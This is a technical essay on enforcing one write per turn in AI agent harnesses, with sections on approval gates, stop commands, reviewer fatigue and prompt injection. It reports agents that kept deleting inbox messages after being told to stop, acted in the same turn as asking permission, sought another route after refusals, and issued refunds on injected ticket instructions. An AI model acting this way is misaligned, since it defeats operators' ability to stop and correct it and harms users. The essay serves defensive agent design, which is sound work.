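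Starting another agent is the extreme case of a single call that can lead to many writes. Trofimov and Novikov point out that booking a flight is one operation for the caller but a workflow for the airline, with steps the caller can't see. The same is true of handing a task to a second agent, which may follow the single-write rule in its own turns and still make dozens of writes before it reports back. If the first agent starts two such helpers in one turn, their writes can also interleave, as happened with the two agents repairing and copying server software.

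The harness should classify a call that starts a helper agent by the tools the helper can use. If the helper has only read tools, starting it is a read, and the agent can start several at once. If the helper has any write tool, starting it is a write, and the limit of one write per turn has to apply inside the helper as well.

When every write call uses up a turn, an agent can finish sooner by doing more in each call, so an agent under pressure to be fast will tend to prefer batch tools and scripts. If this happens, the rule makes the agent's actions coarser and harder to check, which is the opposite of its purpose.

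Developers may encourage batching for other reasons. In Kovalenko and Redchych's training data, completing five tasks in five calls counts as a mistake whenever one batch call would do.

### What to count

The limit could apply to a unit other than the tool call. The table compares three units using invented cases from the shop. It counts orders, mailboxes and accounts as resources, and leaves out the refunds that follow a cancellation.

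| What happens in one turn | Write calls | Resources changed | Destructive effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five calls cancel five orders | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One batch call cancels five orders | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Three calls correct the street, town and postcode on one order | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| One call emails 400 customers | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| One call refunds $5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Calls are the easiest to count, because the harness needs only a label for each tool. But the count depends on which tools exist, as the first two rows show. A limit of one call per turn can also be too strict. In the third row, it leaves the order with a new street and an old town until the agent has finished, and the warehouse might print the shipping label before then.

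Counting changed resources treats the first two rows alike and allows the address correction in one turn. But it requires footprints, which MCP annotations don't include and nobody can reliably give for a shell command. The count also depends on what the designer treats as one resource, since a database could count as a single resource or as a million rows. It also doesn't catch the mass email, which changes only one mailbox.

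A limit on destructive effects covers the mass email but lets the agent batch any writes it can correct later. This is consistent with the earlier finding that waiting only before the dangerous write can add much less overhead than waiting before every write. However, the limit would have allowed the lost update to the customer's store credit, because both writes were correctable. Someone has to notice that a balance is wrong before it can be corrected. The limit also treats a $5 refund the same as a $5,000 one.

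Some systems already take a call's size into account. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software that raises a call's risk level by one step if the call affects more than ten entities, and by another if it handles a batch of more than five items. The software lowers the level by one step if the call affects exactly one entity. Its tools can preview changes without making them, so the harness can check a call's size before the call runs.

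Counting calls and capping how much each one may change is probably the most workable choice. The harness can always count calls, and the cap removes most of the incentive to pack more changes into each one. A batch tool can enforce the cap by rejecting long lists. Scripts are harder to cap, so an agent with a shell needs either an isolated workspace or no access to services where many changes at once would matter.

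### The cost of a wrong label

A write labelled as a read is not subject to the limit, and it may also run twice. Some harnesses start read-only calls before the model's reply is complete. If the connection then drops and the harness requests the reply again, it runs those calls a second time, which Joshi describes as waste that these harnesses accept. Repeating a real read is only wasteful, but a mislabelled tool that adds $20 of store credit could add $40.

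Labelling a read as a write adds a turn. If the harness also uses the label to decide when to ask a person, that person gets needless questions.

Yao, Yang and colleagues estimated both errors for approval prompts. They paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications and estimated what would happen if each application asked the user before every call, except calls to tools labelled read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairs, a destructive call would still run without approval because the tool was mislabelled as read-only or non-destructive. The share of harmless tools that triggered a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These harmless tools were among those their program had flagged as suspicious, so the share among all harmless tools may differ. The single-write rule would make the first error somewhat less often, because it exempts only tools labelled read-only, so a false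 "non-destructive" label wouldn't exempt a write.

How cautious to be with an unlabelled tool depends on the possible harm. Suppose that a write wrongly exempted from the rule has a 10% chance of following an unexpected result the agent hasn't seen, and that it then does as much harm as 50 extra turns. If the tool does write, the expected loss from exempting it is 5 turns. Treating it as a write adds 1 turn whether or not it is one, so caution is worthwhile if the chance that the tool writes is above 1 in 5. If the harm is equal to only one extra turn, caution is never worthwhile.

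Cautious labels also cause the most unnecessary waiting on the tools that the agent uses most. In the runs that Bobadilla and colleagues recorded, 53% of all calls were to the shell. Giving the agent a separate read-only shell would therefore remove more unnecessary waiting than correcting the labels of dozens of rarely used tools.

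## Putting the rule into prompts, API settings and the harness

A developer can ask for one write per turn in the agent's prompt, turn on a setting in the model provider's API, or build the limit into the harness. A prompt instruction is easy to add, but the model may not follow it. The API settings are more reliable, but they limit lookups as well as writes. Only the harness can allow the lookups and block a second write, because it has both the calls and the labels that mark each one as a lookup or a write.

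### Instructions in the prompt

The policy in τ-bench limits the agent to one tool call at a time, and some coding agents have related instructions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents, most of it from July 2026. One of them, Mini-SWE-Agent, is a research system of about 100 lines whose prompt allows exactly one shell command per turn. The prompt of Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, forbids editing a file in the same turn that the model first reads it. This rule is meant to stop the model from writing an edit before it has seen the file's contents, but it still allows several edits in one turn.

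Other prompts encourage parallel calls. Barbaste and colleagues quote an instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to run tool calls in parallel whenever possible, especially file reads. Anthropic offers developers a paragraph that urges Claude to err on the side of more parallel calls, with examples that are all reads. It also suggests a milder sentence asking Claude to batch only independent calls. This serves nearly the same purpose as a single-write rule, but the model has to judge which calls are independent, and the calls to cancel the jacket and to replace it look independent. A developer who adds a single-write instruction should also check that any general instruction to make parallel calls elsewhere in the prompt applies only to lookups.

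How well a model follows such conventions depends on its training, and later training can undo them. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by having a teacher model score its own attempts word by word. They tested it on τ²-bench, a later relative of τ-bench in which simulated customers contact an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Customers in τ²-bench don't see text that the model writes alongside a tool call, so an agent that needs an answer has to ask its question without calling a tool and wait for the reply.

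Before training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which every action returns an observation, the student made a tool call in only 0.04% of the turns in which it asked the customer for something. After the training, it did so in 94.3% of them, and its success rate on τ²-bench fell from 41.5% to 6.6%. In 55.8% of its conversations, at least one call relied on information or permission that the student had requested in the same turn and not yet received. In one conversation, it asked for the customer's ID and immediately looked up an example ID from the tool's documentation. The teacher and a student trained on both household chores and customer service rarely did this.

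Even a one-call limit lets an agent ask a question and make a call in the same turn, before it has the answer. This isn't always harmful, since training on maths problems with a code tool also made such turns more common while raising success to 51.0%. It is harmful when the call depends on the answer, so a single-write prompt for a customer-facing agent should require the agent to wait for the customer's reply as well as for tool results.

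In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe building Munin, a research assistant that searches a laboratory's own collection of papers. The model called its tools too often, and two attempts to correct this through the prompt failed. They then capped calls at 30 per answer in the code.

Prompt text can also describe a safeguard that doesn't exist. The edit tool's description in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, says that an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file, but Barbaste and colleagues found nothing in the tool's code that tracks reads. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* does enforce this rule, blocking edits to files the agent hasn't read in the current session. It also compares a hash of the file's contents to detect outside changes.

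Finally, whoever maintains the prompt can change it. In April 2026, Mistral Vibe's prompt had a rule against committing code, but by July it included instructions for doing so. Codex fetches its prompts from OpenAI's servers, so its instructions can change without an update to the installed program. A developer who relies on a rule in a vendor's prompt would have to check regularly that it is still there.

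### Settings in the providers' APIs

Anthropic's `disable_parallel_tool_use` setting goes inside the part of the request that controls tool choice. With the default tool choice, Claude then makes at most one call per response. If the developer has required Claude to use a tool, it makes exactly one. Several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, don't support forced tool use, so with this setting they always make at most one call. OpenAI's counterpart is `parallel_tool_calls`, which limits the model to at most one call per response when set to false.

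Both settings impose the one-call rule, so lookups can't run in parallel either. Suppose the shop assistant needs to look up an order, a price, a stock level and a delivery date, and then make two writes. This takes six turns of tool calls with either setting, but three under a single-write rule that batches the lookups first.

One advantage of the settings over a limit in the harness is that the model never writes a second call, so it doesn't use tokens on calls that the harness would refuse. A setting may be enough for an agent that makes few lookups or whose lookups usually depend on each other.

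A developer can recover some of the lost speed by changing the setting between requests. The harness might start by allowing parallel calls but offering only the lookup tools and a tool that the model calls when it is ready to act. Once the model calls that tool, the harness would add the write tools and limit the model to one call per response. This suits tasks that begin with a separate research phase. If lookups and writes alternate, the agent would spend many turns switching between modes.

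### How often models group writes

The rule has an effect only when a model would otherwise have requested several writes at once. In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan measured how often this happens, with results ranging from never to always.

The lowest rates of grouped writes come from τ-bench. Over 431 turns with tool calls in its shop and airline tasks, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and made changes one at a time. Of GPT-4o's 52 turns that contained a consequential call, 9 contained several writes. None of Claude's 19 did, but a model that grouped its writes one time in ten would still have about a 14% chance of showing no case in 19 turns. If the agents were working under the benchmark's usual policy, GPT-4o also broke an explicit instruction in its nine grouped turns.

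The highest rate comes from five tasks that Khan chose because each calls for two consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying someone, or merging a change and announcing it. GPT-4o requested both steps in the same turn in all 500 runs. *Stop Means Stop* treats the steps as independent, but in three of the five tasks the second appears to be a message about the first. Waiting for the first step's result would help in these tasks, because if a merge fails, the announcement is false, like the email confirming a cancellation that never happened.

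The two results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of any general caution in the model. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two writes. In 41 of those shop tasks and 14 of those airline tasks, two writes come in a row, with no lookup between them. In about six out of ten shop tasks and seven out of ten airline tasks, therefore, the single-write rule would not affect an agent that follows the reference solutions.

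Khan also measured how often a model puts a consequential call in the same turn as a harmless lookup. This breaks only the stricter version of the rule, in which a write must be alone in its turn. In 1,000 runs over ten tasks, GPT-4o did this 14% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 4% of the runs in which it made the consequential call, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%, and DeepSeek V4-flash in none.

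These averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75% of runs of a clean-up task but never in a transfer task, where Claude combined them in 34% of runs. A developer who tests a model on only a few tasks could easily conclude that it never combines calls.

The service used to reach a model also affects whether it combines calls. Llama 3.3 70B almost never combined the calls when Khan reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Through another provider, Together, it combined them in 8% of the runs that could be classified, and in 90% of those for the clean-up task. A control test showed that the low rate came from the connection rather than the model. With the consequential tool removed, Llama and two other models reached through OpenRouter never combined two harmless lookups in 90 trials, whereas GPT-4o did so in 12 of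 15. An agent that has always made one call at a time may therefore start combining calls when its developer changes provider.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several generations of models since the versions tested, which include GPT-4o from 2024. The figures show how widely the habit can vary, but they don't give a rate for a current model. Developers can measure their own agents from logs by dividing the number of tool calls by the number of responses that contain any, as Anthropic suggests. Restricting the calculation to writes shows how often the rule would apply.

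### How coding agents run several calls

Once the calls reach the harness, it decides how to run them. Seven of the agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined show the range of designs:

| Agent | Calls that run one at a time | Calls that may overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Any call not marked as safe to overlap | Neighbouring safe calls, up to ten |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Any call not marked as parallel, under an exclusive lock | Calls marked as parallel |
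| Gemini CLI (Google) | File edits, and any call that the model tells to wait | Other calls |
| OpenHands | Calls that use the same file, terminal or browser | Calls on different resources, though the default limit is one at a time |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | All calls in the turn, unless each is read-only or confined to a separate path | Up to eight calls that meet this condition |
| Pi | Edits to the same file | Other calls |
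| OpenCode | None | All calls, with no cap |

The entry for Claude Code comes from source code that was circulating in March 2026, so the current version may differ.

As Barbaste and colleagues describe them, none of the eleven loops returns to the model after the first of several writes. The more cautious designs just run the writes one after another. For example, suppose a model asks Claude Code in one turn to read two files, edit one of them, read a third and run the tests. The harness runs the first two reads together, then the edit, the third read and the tests one at a time. That order prevents the tests from running on a half-edited file, but the model sees the result of the edit only after the tests have run, so it can't reconsider the test command if the edit went wrong.

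Gemini CLI's harness adds a yes-or-no argument called `wait_for_previous` to every tool, which lets the model hold a call until the earlier ones have finished. The shop assistant could use such a flag to place the replacement order after the cancellation. This is still serial execution, and the model would have to recognise in advance that the sequence mattered.

OpenHands protects shared resources with locks, which work much like the conflict test for footprints. Two edits to the same file must run one at a time, but an edit and a browser action can overlap if the user raises the default limit. Neither the locks nor the footprint test accounts for what the customer wants.

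The concurrency labels that these harnesses already have are a poor basis for a single-write rule, because an action that is safe to overlap with others isn't necessarily read-only. Emails to different people are writes, but they can go out at the same moment without interfering with each other, so a harness that reused the label could let several through. It could also hold back harmless page loads, because lookups that share a browser window may have to take turns.

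Serial execution is reasonable for an agent that edits local files, because version control can restore a file after a bad edit and a failed test often exposes the error. However, eight of the eleven agents can also use the Model Context Protocol to connect to outside tools that may send messages or change a company's records. The harness handles those calls with mechanisms designed to prevent file conflicts.

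Simple harnesses have the same gap. Barbaste and colleagues end with a sample harness of about 90 lines for developers to copy. It runs the calls from each response in order, and if one fails, it records the error and runs the next one. In the jacket example, where the first jacket has already shipped, the harness would record the failed cancellation and then buy the second jacket.

### A loop that stops after one write

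The sample harness needs only a small change to enforce the single-write rule. The following pseudocode allows reads beside the write:

```
repeat:
    reply = ask the model, given the history
    add reply to the history
    if reply contains no calls: return reply

    if reply was cut off:
        for each call:
            result = "Not executed: the response was cut off."
    else:
        W = the first call that has no "read" label
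        run the reads listed before W, in parallel
        run W, if there is one, and wait for its result
        run the reads listed after W, in parallel
        for each later write:
            result = "Not executed: one write per turn. Read the
                      results, then request this again if it
                      is still right."

    add all the results to the history, one for each call
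```

In the shipped jacket example, the replacement and email calls each receive a "not executed" result, and the model chooses its next action with the failed cancellation in its context. This loop also stops if the cancellation succeeds but the refund comes as store credit, whereas serial execution that stops only at the first failure would continue.

A failed write has to count toward the turn's limit too, even if it changed nothing, because the agent should often change its plan in response to the failure.

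The pseudocode keeps reads on their own side of the write, so a status lookup listed after a cancellation returns the new status.

The model still chooses the write before it sees the results of any reads listed ahead of it in the same turn. A developer who wants the agent to see those results first can use the stricter version, in which a write must be the only call in its turn. If a turn contains both reads and writes, the harness runs the reads and holds back the writes. The model then has to request the write again after seeing the results. This version needs a limit on repeats, because a model that adds a lookup to every write would never have a write run.

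#### Results for calls that did not run

Anthropic requires the harness to return all of a turn's results, including those for skipped calls, together in the next message, before any text. If a developer sends each result in a separate message, Claude tends to make fewer parallel calls in later turns. So if a harness returned the write's result separately from the lookup results, Claude would gradually stop batching lookups, and this version of the rule would lose its speed advantage over the one-call rule.

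The result returned for a skipped call should state that the call didn't run, why it didn't, and that the model may drop it. A bare error could lead the model to repair a call that had no fault. In Anthropic's example, the reason given for skipping a write is that the preceding one failed, but under a single-write rule the preceding write may have succeeded.

There is some evidence that models cope with refusals. When Fischer and colleagues cut off Munin's access to the internet, the models kept requesting web searches, and the harness returned an ordinary error each time. With two Qwen models, every question with a failed tool call still got a final answer. With gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, 2 of 57 did not. The test is only a partial guide because the searches stayed forbidden, whereas a model can retry a blocked write one turn later. The final answers also weren't necessarily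 correct.

The model might resend the whole remaining batch each turn. For five writes, it would then generate 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 calls. This would still satisfy the rule, but the model would be repeating its plan instead of reconsidering it. *Stop Means Stop* leaves open whether models group their calls more or less after seeing some held back. An instruction in the prompt is useful even though the harness enforces the limit, because a model that follows it won't waste tokens on calls that the harness won't run.

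Repeated requests can also wrongly trigger a harness's safeguards against loops. Gemini CLI stops its loop after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three in a row. These checks are meant to catch a stuck agent, but they may also flag a model that keeps requesting a held-back write. A single-write harness should leave skipped calls out of the count.

#### Responses that end too early

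A model's response can reach its length limit in the middle of a tool call. Some harnesses repair the unfinished arguments so that the call can still run, but the repaired call may be valid and still wrong. A refund of $1,500 could lose its last two digits and become $15. Barbaste and colleagues report that Pi, which runs calls in parallel by default, does not run any call from a response that was cut off.

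The pseudocode follows the same rule. If a response is cut off, the harness discards even a first write whose arguments are complete, and the model can request it again in the next turn. The harness therefore can't start a write while the response is still arriving, because the response could still be cut off.

#### Questions to the user

A harness could also prevent the failure that Kong and colleagues found, in which the agent asks a question and acts without waiting for the answer. A program can't easily recognise a question in free text, but if the agent has to ask through a tool, the harness can detect the call and hold back any write in the same turn. The user's reply then arrives as the tool's result.

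#### Adding the rule to an existing agent

People who use a ready-made agent often can't rewrite its loop. Some agents, including Claude Code and Mistral Vibe, let users attach hooks, which are small programs that run before a tool call and can block it. A hook could allow the first write and block any others until the model responds again.

Such a hook must reset its count at each model response, not at each user message. If the agent runs calls in parallel, the hook must also check and increment the count in a single step. Otherwise, it could read a count of zero for two writes that start together and allow both.

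### Tools without a label

The pseudocode treats a call as a write unless its tool is labeled "read". Claude Code and Codex handle concurrency similarly, running a tool alone unless its developer has marked it as able to run alongside others. Pi and OpenCode let most calls overlap by default.

The two possible mistakes differ in how much harm they do and how easily people notice them. If the harness treats a lookup as a write, the agent is slower on every task that uses that lookup, and developers can find the tool that needs a label from the "not executed" results in the log. If the harness treats a write as a lookup, everything appears normal until two writes conflict or the wrong email goes out. Developers are therefore likely to correct an overly cautious default but leave an overly permissive one in place.

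The permissive default makes most sense for an agent that does little except look things up. Munin, which has about 45 tools besides its four main components, is close to this. It mostly searches, reads papers and runs code in a sandbox without network access. With one of the Qwen models, Fischer and colleagues measured an average of 7.3 tool calls and 67 seconds per question, compared with 16 seconds without tools. An unlabelled tool in such a system is probably a lookup, so treating it as a write could make users wait longer without protecting anything.

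Treating unlabelled tools as reads is most reasonable when the harness's developers wrote the tools themselves, but they could then label all of them in an afternoon and would have little need for a default. Defaults matter most for tools that come from someone else, whose effects the developers know least about. A harness could therefore treat unlabelled built-in tools as reads and unlabelled tools from outside servers as writes.

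Some tools change only the agent's own records. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the tool that updates the agent's task plan isn't labelled read-only, because it changes the state of the harness. If a harness used that label to enforce the one-write limit, an agent that ticked off a step in its plan couldn't edit a file until the next turn. The harness should exempt such tools from the limit, since nobody else depends on the agent's plan.

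A model may also call a tool that doesn't exist. Khan excluded 117 of 1,000 Llama runs because the model invented tool names, mostly on the hardest tasks. The safest response is to run nothing and return an error that lists the real tools. Some harnesses have a fallback for unknown names, such as passing them to a general-purpose tool. That fallback can change state, so it should count as a write.

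## Human approval, stopping and injected instructions

Limiting an agent's writes doesn't ensure that each one is a good idea, so many developers add an approval gate for payments, deletions and other destructive writes. The harness pauses until a person accepts or rejects the action. The gate is useful only if nothing that depends on the decision happens during the pause, and several widely used agent frameworks don't guarantee that.

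### What operators expect of a pause

In an example from OpenAI's guide to approvals, a support agent has a tool that cancels orders and requires approval. The model can still decide to cancel an order, but the run pauses until the operator approves or rejects the cancellation. LangChain says that interrupts in its LangGraph framework "pause graph execution" (the graph is the whole workflow) until outside input arrives.

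An operator who reads this will expect the pause to cover the whole run. *Stop Means Stop* expresses that expectation as four conditions: no gated action runs between the pause and the decision, a rejected action never runs, each action runs at most once even after the run resumes, and nothing further takes effect once the operator has seen the run stop.

A question in the agent's text doesn't create such a pause. *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a user's bug report on Google's developer forum, describes an agent that asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited a file in the same turn. A limit on writes per turn doesn't prevent this, but a gate in the harness would have held back the edit regardless of the agent's text.

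### Writes that run during the pause

Suppose the shop assistant requests a $400 refund and an email telling the customer about it. Only the refund needs a manager's approval, so the harness pauses it and sends the email. When the manager rejects the refund, the customer has already read that the money is coming.

Khan tested for this kind of failure with small workflows that contained no language model. Each workflow put an approval gate and an action with a side effect in the same step, and recorded when the action ran. Five implementations can pause for approval before a tool runs: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. All five ran the action with the side effect during the pause. A sixth framework, CrewAI, requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no gate to test.

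These frameworks schedule their work in four quite different ways, so a single bug can't explain the result. The OpenAI Agents SDK most closely matches the single-write rule because each step is one model turn and the two actions are parallel tool calls.

To find out which actions run while a workflow is paused at a gate, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph, which groups tasks that are ready at the same time into one step. Each workflow had three to eight tasks, including one gate and one to three actions with side effects. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 actions in later steps on other branches did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the gate on its own branch.

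A quicker reviewer couldn't stop the other actions in the step, because they finish before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver a decision. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

Khan found no warning about this in the documentation of the tested frameworks. The documentation of Strands Agents, which was not tested, does state that when one tool interrupts, all the tools running concurrently will still execute.

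### Serialize, leak or check separately

Khan also argues that a framework has only three options when a gated write and another write share a step. The argument assumes that the framework can run both writes at the same time and that the gate pauses only its own branch.

If nothing makes the second write wait for the decision, it leaks, meaning that it runs during the pause. If the step's own schedule makes it wait, the framework has serialized the writes and no longer runs them together. The only other option is a separate admission check, a component outside that schedule which holds each write until it has a verdict. The check could be part of the framework, but Khan puts it outside because one external check can serve several frameworks and doesn't depend on each of them shipping a fix.

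The single-write rule avoids the problem by keeping the two writes in separate turns, so the model reads the refund's rejection before it drafts any email. Serialization also gives up parallel writes, but a framework that only serializes the refund and the email may still send the email after the refund is rejected.

Khan's external check, SoundGate, is a separate program. A wrapper of about 20 lines submits each write to it and runs the write only if SoundGate releases it. SoundGate keeps blocking a write that a person has rejected and blocks anything that arrives from a cancelled run. Lookups don't pass through it, so they continue during a pause. In 20 shop conversations from τ-bench with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 writes and typically added about a millisecond to each.

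SoundGate holds a write for a decision only if the developer has marked that write as needing approval, so it would release the email about the refund unless the developer had marked emails too. It also can't check a tool without the wrapper. Developers can reduce this risk by blocking the tools' network access to everything except SoundGate, so that an unwrapped tool gets an error when it tries to reach an outside service.

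### What the live runs measured

Khan then tested whether real models trigger the leak. Four models attempted three tasks 100 times each, and a LangGraph workflow carried out the resulting action. The action ran during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. When the same actions went through SoundGate, none ran.

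These results are limited evidence about the single-write rule. The test counted turns that combined one consequential call with at least one lookup, and such turns break only the stricter version of the rule, which requires a write to be alone in its turn. Khan also chose the three tasks because they were likely to produce this combination.

The test workflow matters even more, because it put the approval gate on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action was bound to run without approval whenever the model combined the calls, and it did so every time. An operator would normally attach the gate to the action itself, as OpenAI does with its cancellation tool, so the cancellation would wait for approval while only the lookups went ahead. The figure of 215 therefore measures how often these models combined a write with a lookup, not how often gated writes bypassed their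 own gates.

Both versions of the single-write rule prevent the more harmful case, in which a write that needs human approval shares a turn with one that doesn't, like the refund and the email. How much this matters depends on how often the model puts several writes in one turn, which varies greatly between tasks.

Neither version would have fixed the test workflow. The stricter one would have separated the write from the lookups, so the run would no longer have counted as a leak. But if the gate were on another branch, a write that arrived alone would also have bypassed it. The same applies to any workflow where the developer, rather than the model, starts a gate and a write in parallel. The developer has to put the gate before the write on the same branch or add a separate admission check.

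### Stopping an agent partway

Operators sometimes need to stop an agent that never asked for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Even a proper cancel command can fail to stop an action that has already started. In all five Python frameworks that Khan tested, a tool running in its own thread completed its action after the operator had seen the run cancelled. The single-write rule can't stop that action either, but it limits each agent to one write in progress, whereas a parallel batch could have several.

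When the harness runs a batch serially, the number of actions that run after a stop request depends on when the harness checks for one. Joshi compares checking once per step, which adds little overhead but can let a tool run after the request, with checking before every tool starts. *Sema Code* (2026), which describes an embeddable coding agent, uses the second method. If a turn contains five writes and the harness checks only at the start, a stop request during the first write doesn't prevent the other four. With one write per turn, even checking once per step lets no more than one write run after the request.

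The model also needs an accurate account of what happened, because it bases its next write on that account. Joshi warns of a harness that closes an open approval request when the operator stops the run, then sends the model the message "denied, do not retry", although nobody refused the action. The agent may later abandon an action the operator still wants. If the harness leaves the request on the screen, a late click on "Allow" can run the action after the stop.

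Some approvals take hours. The business software that Pan and Hou describe returns a notice that approval is pending and lets the agent work on other tasks in the meantime. The decision reaches the agent later as a separate event. This keeps one risky action from blocking everything else, but it conflicts with the single-write rule if those other tasks include writes. The notice isn't the result of the write, so a harness that follows the rule should allow only lookups until the decision arrives.

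### How carefully people review requests

An approval gate also relies on the person's judgement. The evidence from 2026 suggests that people often approve requests they should refuse:

| Study | What people reviewed | Requests they should have refused | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands in a coding session | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | Office and purchasing actions | Half | 45.0% |
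| Yan | A day of actions by a personal assistant | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest figure. The company had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

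Anthropic was arguing for its automatic reviewer, a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But the company's usage data is consistent with the test results, since users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show how many dangerous ones users approve.

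In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, people approved 55.0% of the requests that broke the restrictions. In Yan's study, 34 people without a software background approved or denied every action in a simulated day. They stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, but most participants let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport.

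People caught the smallest share of bad requests in the study where those requests were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause, but bad requests are probably even rarer in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention over many prompts "approval fatigue". Some people respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of damaged or lost files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

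### Approving one write at a time

The single-write rule lets a reviewer see the result of each action before judging the next. Suppose a manager at the shop has to approve the cancellation, the replacement and the email. If the harness presents all three together, the manager doesn't yet know whether the cancellation will work. Under the rule, the second prompt can show that the order has been cancelled and that the refund will come as store credit, which may change the manager's mind about the replacement.

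The drawback is that the approver is interrupted three times instead of once, and waits for the model before each interruption. The number of interruptions rises only if the harness would otherwise have asked for one approval for the whole batch. If every write needs its own approval anyway, the rule spreads the prompts out without adding any.

None of these studies compared approving a batch of writes with approving the same writes separately, but they suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people careful. In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance for whether the assistant could always take a kind of action, never take it, or had to ask. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. The two rates aren't fully comparable,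 because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it.

The contents of the approval prompt may matter more. In an invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, so a prompt that shows only this write doesn't reveal the problem. A single-write rule can make such cases harder to spot, because it separates the copying from the sending.

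People approved fewer bad requests when the prompt showed the user's original restriction and the history of the task. They approved 55.0% of bad requests with the conventional prompt, 32.5% with a chronological log, and 24.2% when the display linked the relevant events to the pending action. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The prompts with more context also took longer to read, with a median of about 33 seconds for the linked display and 16 for the conventional one. Three approvals with the linked display would take the shop's manager more than a minute and a half.

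It therefore makes sense to require individual approval only for destructive writes, and to show the manager the original request and the last result each time. The manager could approve the other writes once, as part of a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they read plans more closely, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

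A rejection should also tell the agent which outcome the person doesn't want. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The single-write rule gives the agent a new turn after every refusal, which it can use to reconsider or to look for a way around the refusal.

### Injected instructions

An agent reads emails, web pages and documents that other people wrote, and some of this text may contain instructions meant for the agent. If the agent follows them, the attacker who wrote them can use whatever tools the agent has. This is called prompt injection, and limiting the number of state-changing actions per turn does little to prevent it.

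In one of Khan's tests, a support ticket contained an injected instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Each of those turns contained only one consequential call, so the single-write rule would have allowed the refund.

More recent models can be much harder to hijack. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the automatic reviewer, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with its own automatic review. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action, such as financial fraud or leaking sensitive data, which may need only one write.

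A leak may not even require a state-changing action, because a request to an outside website can carry private data in its arguments, and a harness that labels the request as a lookup won't count it. Defences against injection therefore have to take into account what an action does and where its data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make each new file, and blocks actions that would break the user's restrictions. With one small model, it reduced the number of attack runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

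### How much damage before someone notices

When an attack needs many writes, the rule can limit the damage by slowing the agent down. Suppose a hijacked agent makes *k* harmful writes per turn, and a reviewer who sees each turn after its writes have run notices the problem with probability *d* each time. The reviewer stops the agent after 1/*d* turns on average, so the agent makes an average of *k*/*d* harmful writes. At *d* = 0.2, that is 5 harmful writes with one write per turn and 20 with four.

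This bound applies to the rate of damage, because the rule doesn't limit the number of writes per task. If the attack needs only one write, that write runs before the first review. If it needs four, the expected number of writes that run is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 3, at one write per turn, compared with 4 in a single batch. The rule then saves about one write instead of 15.

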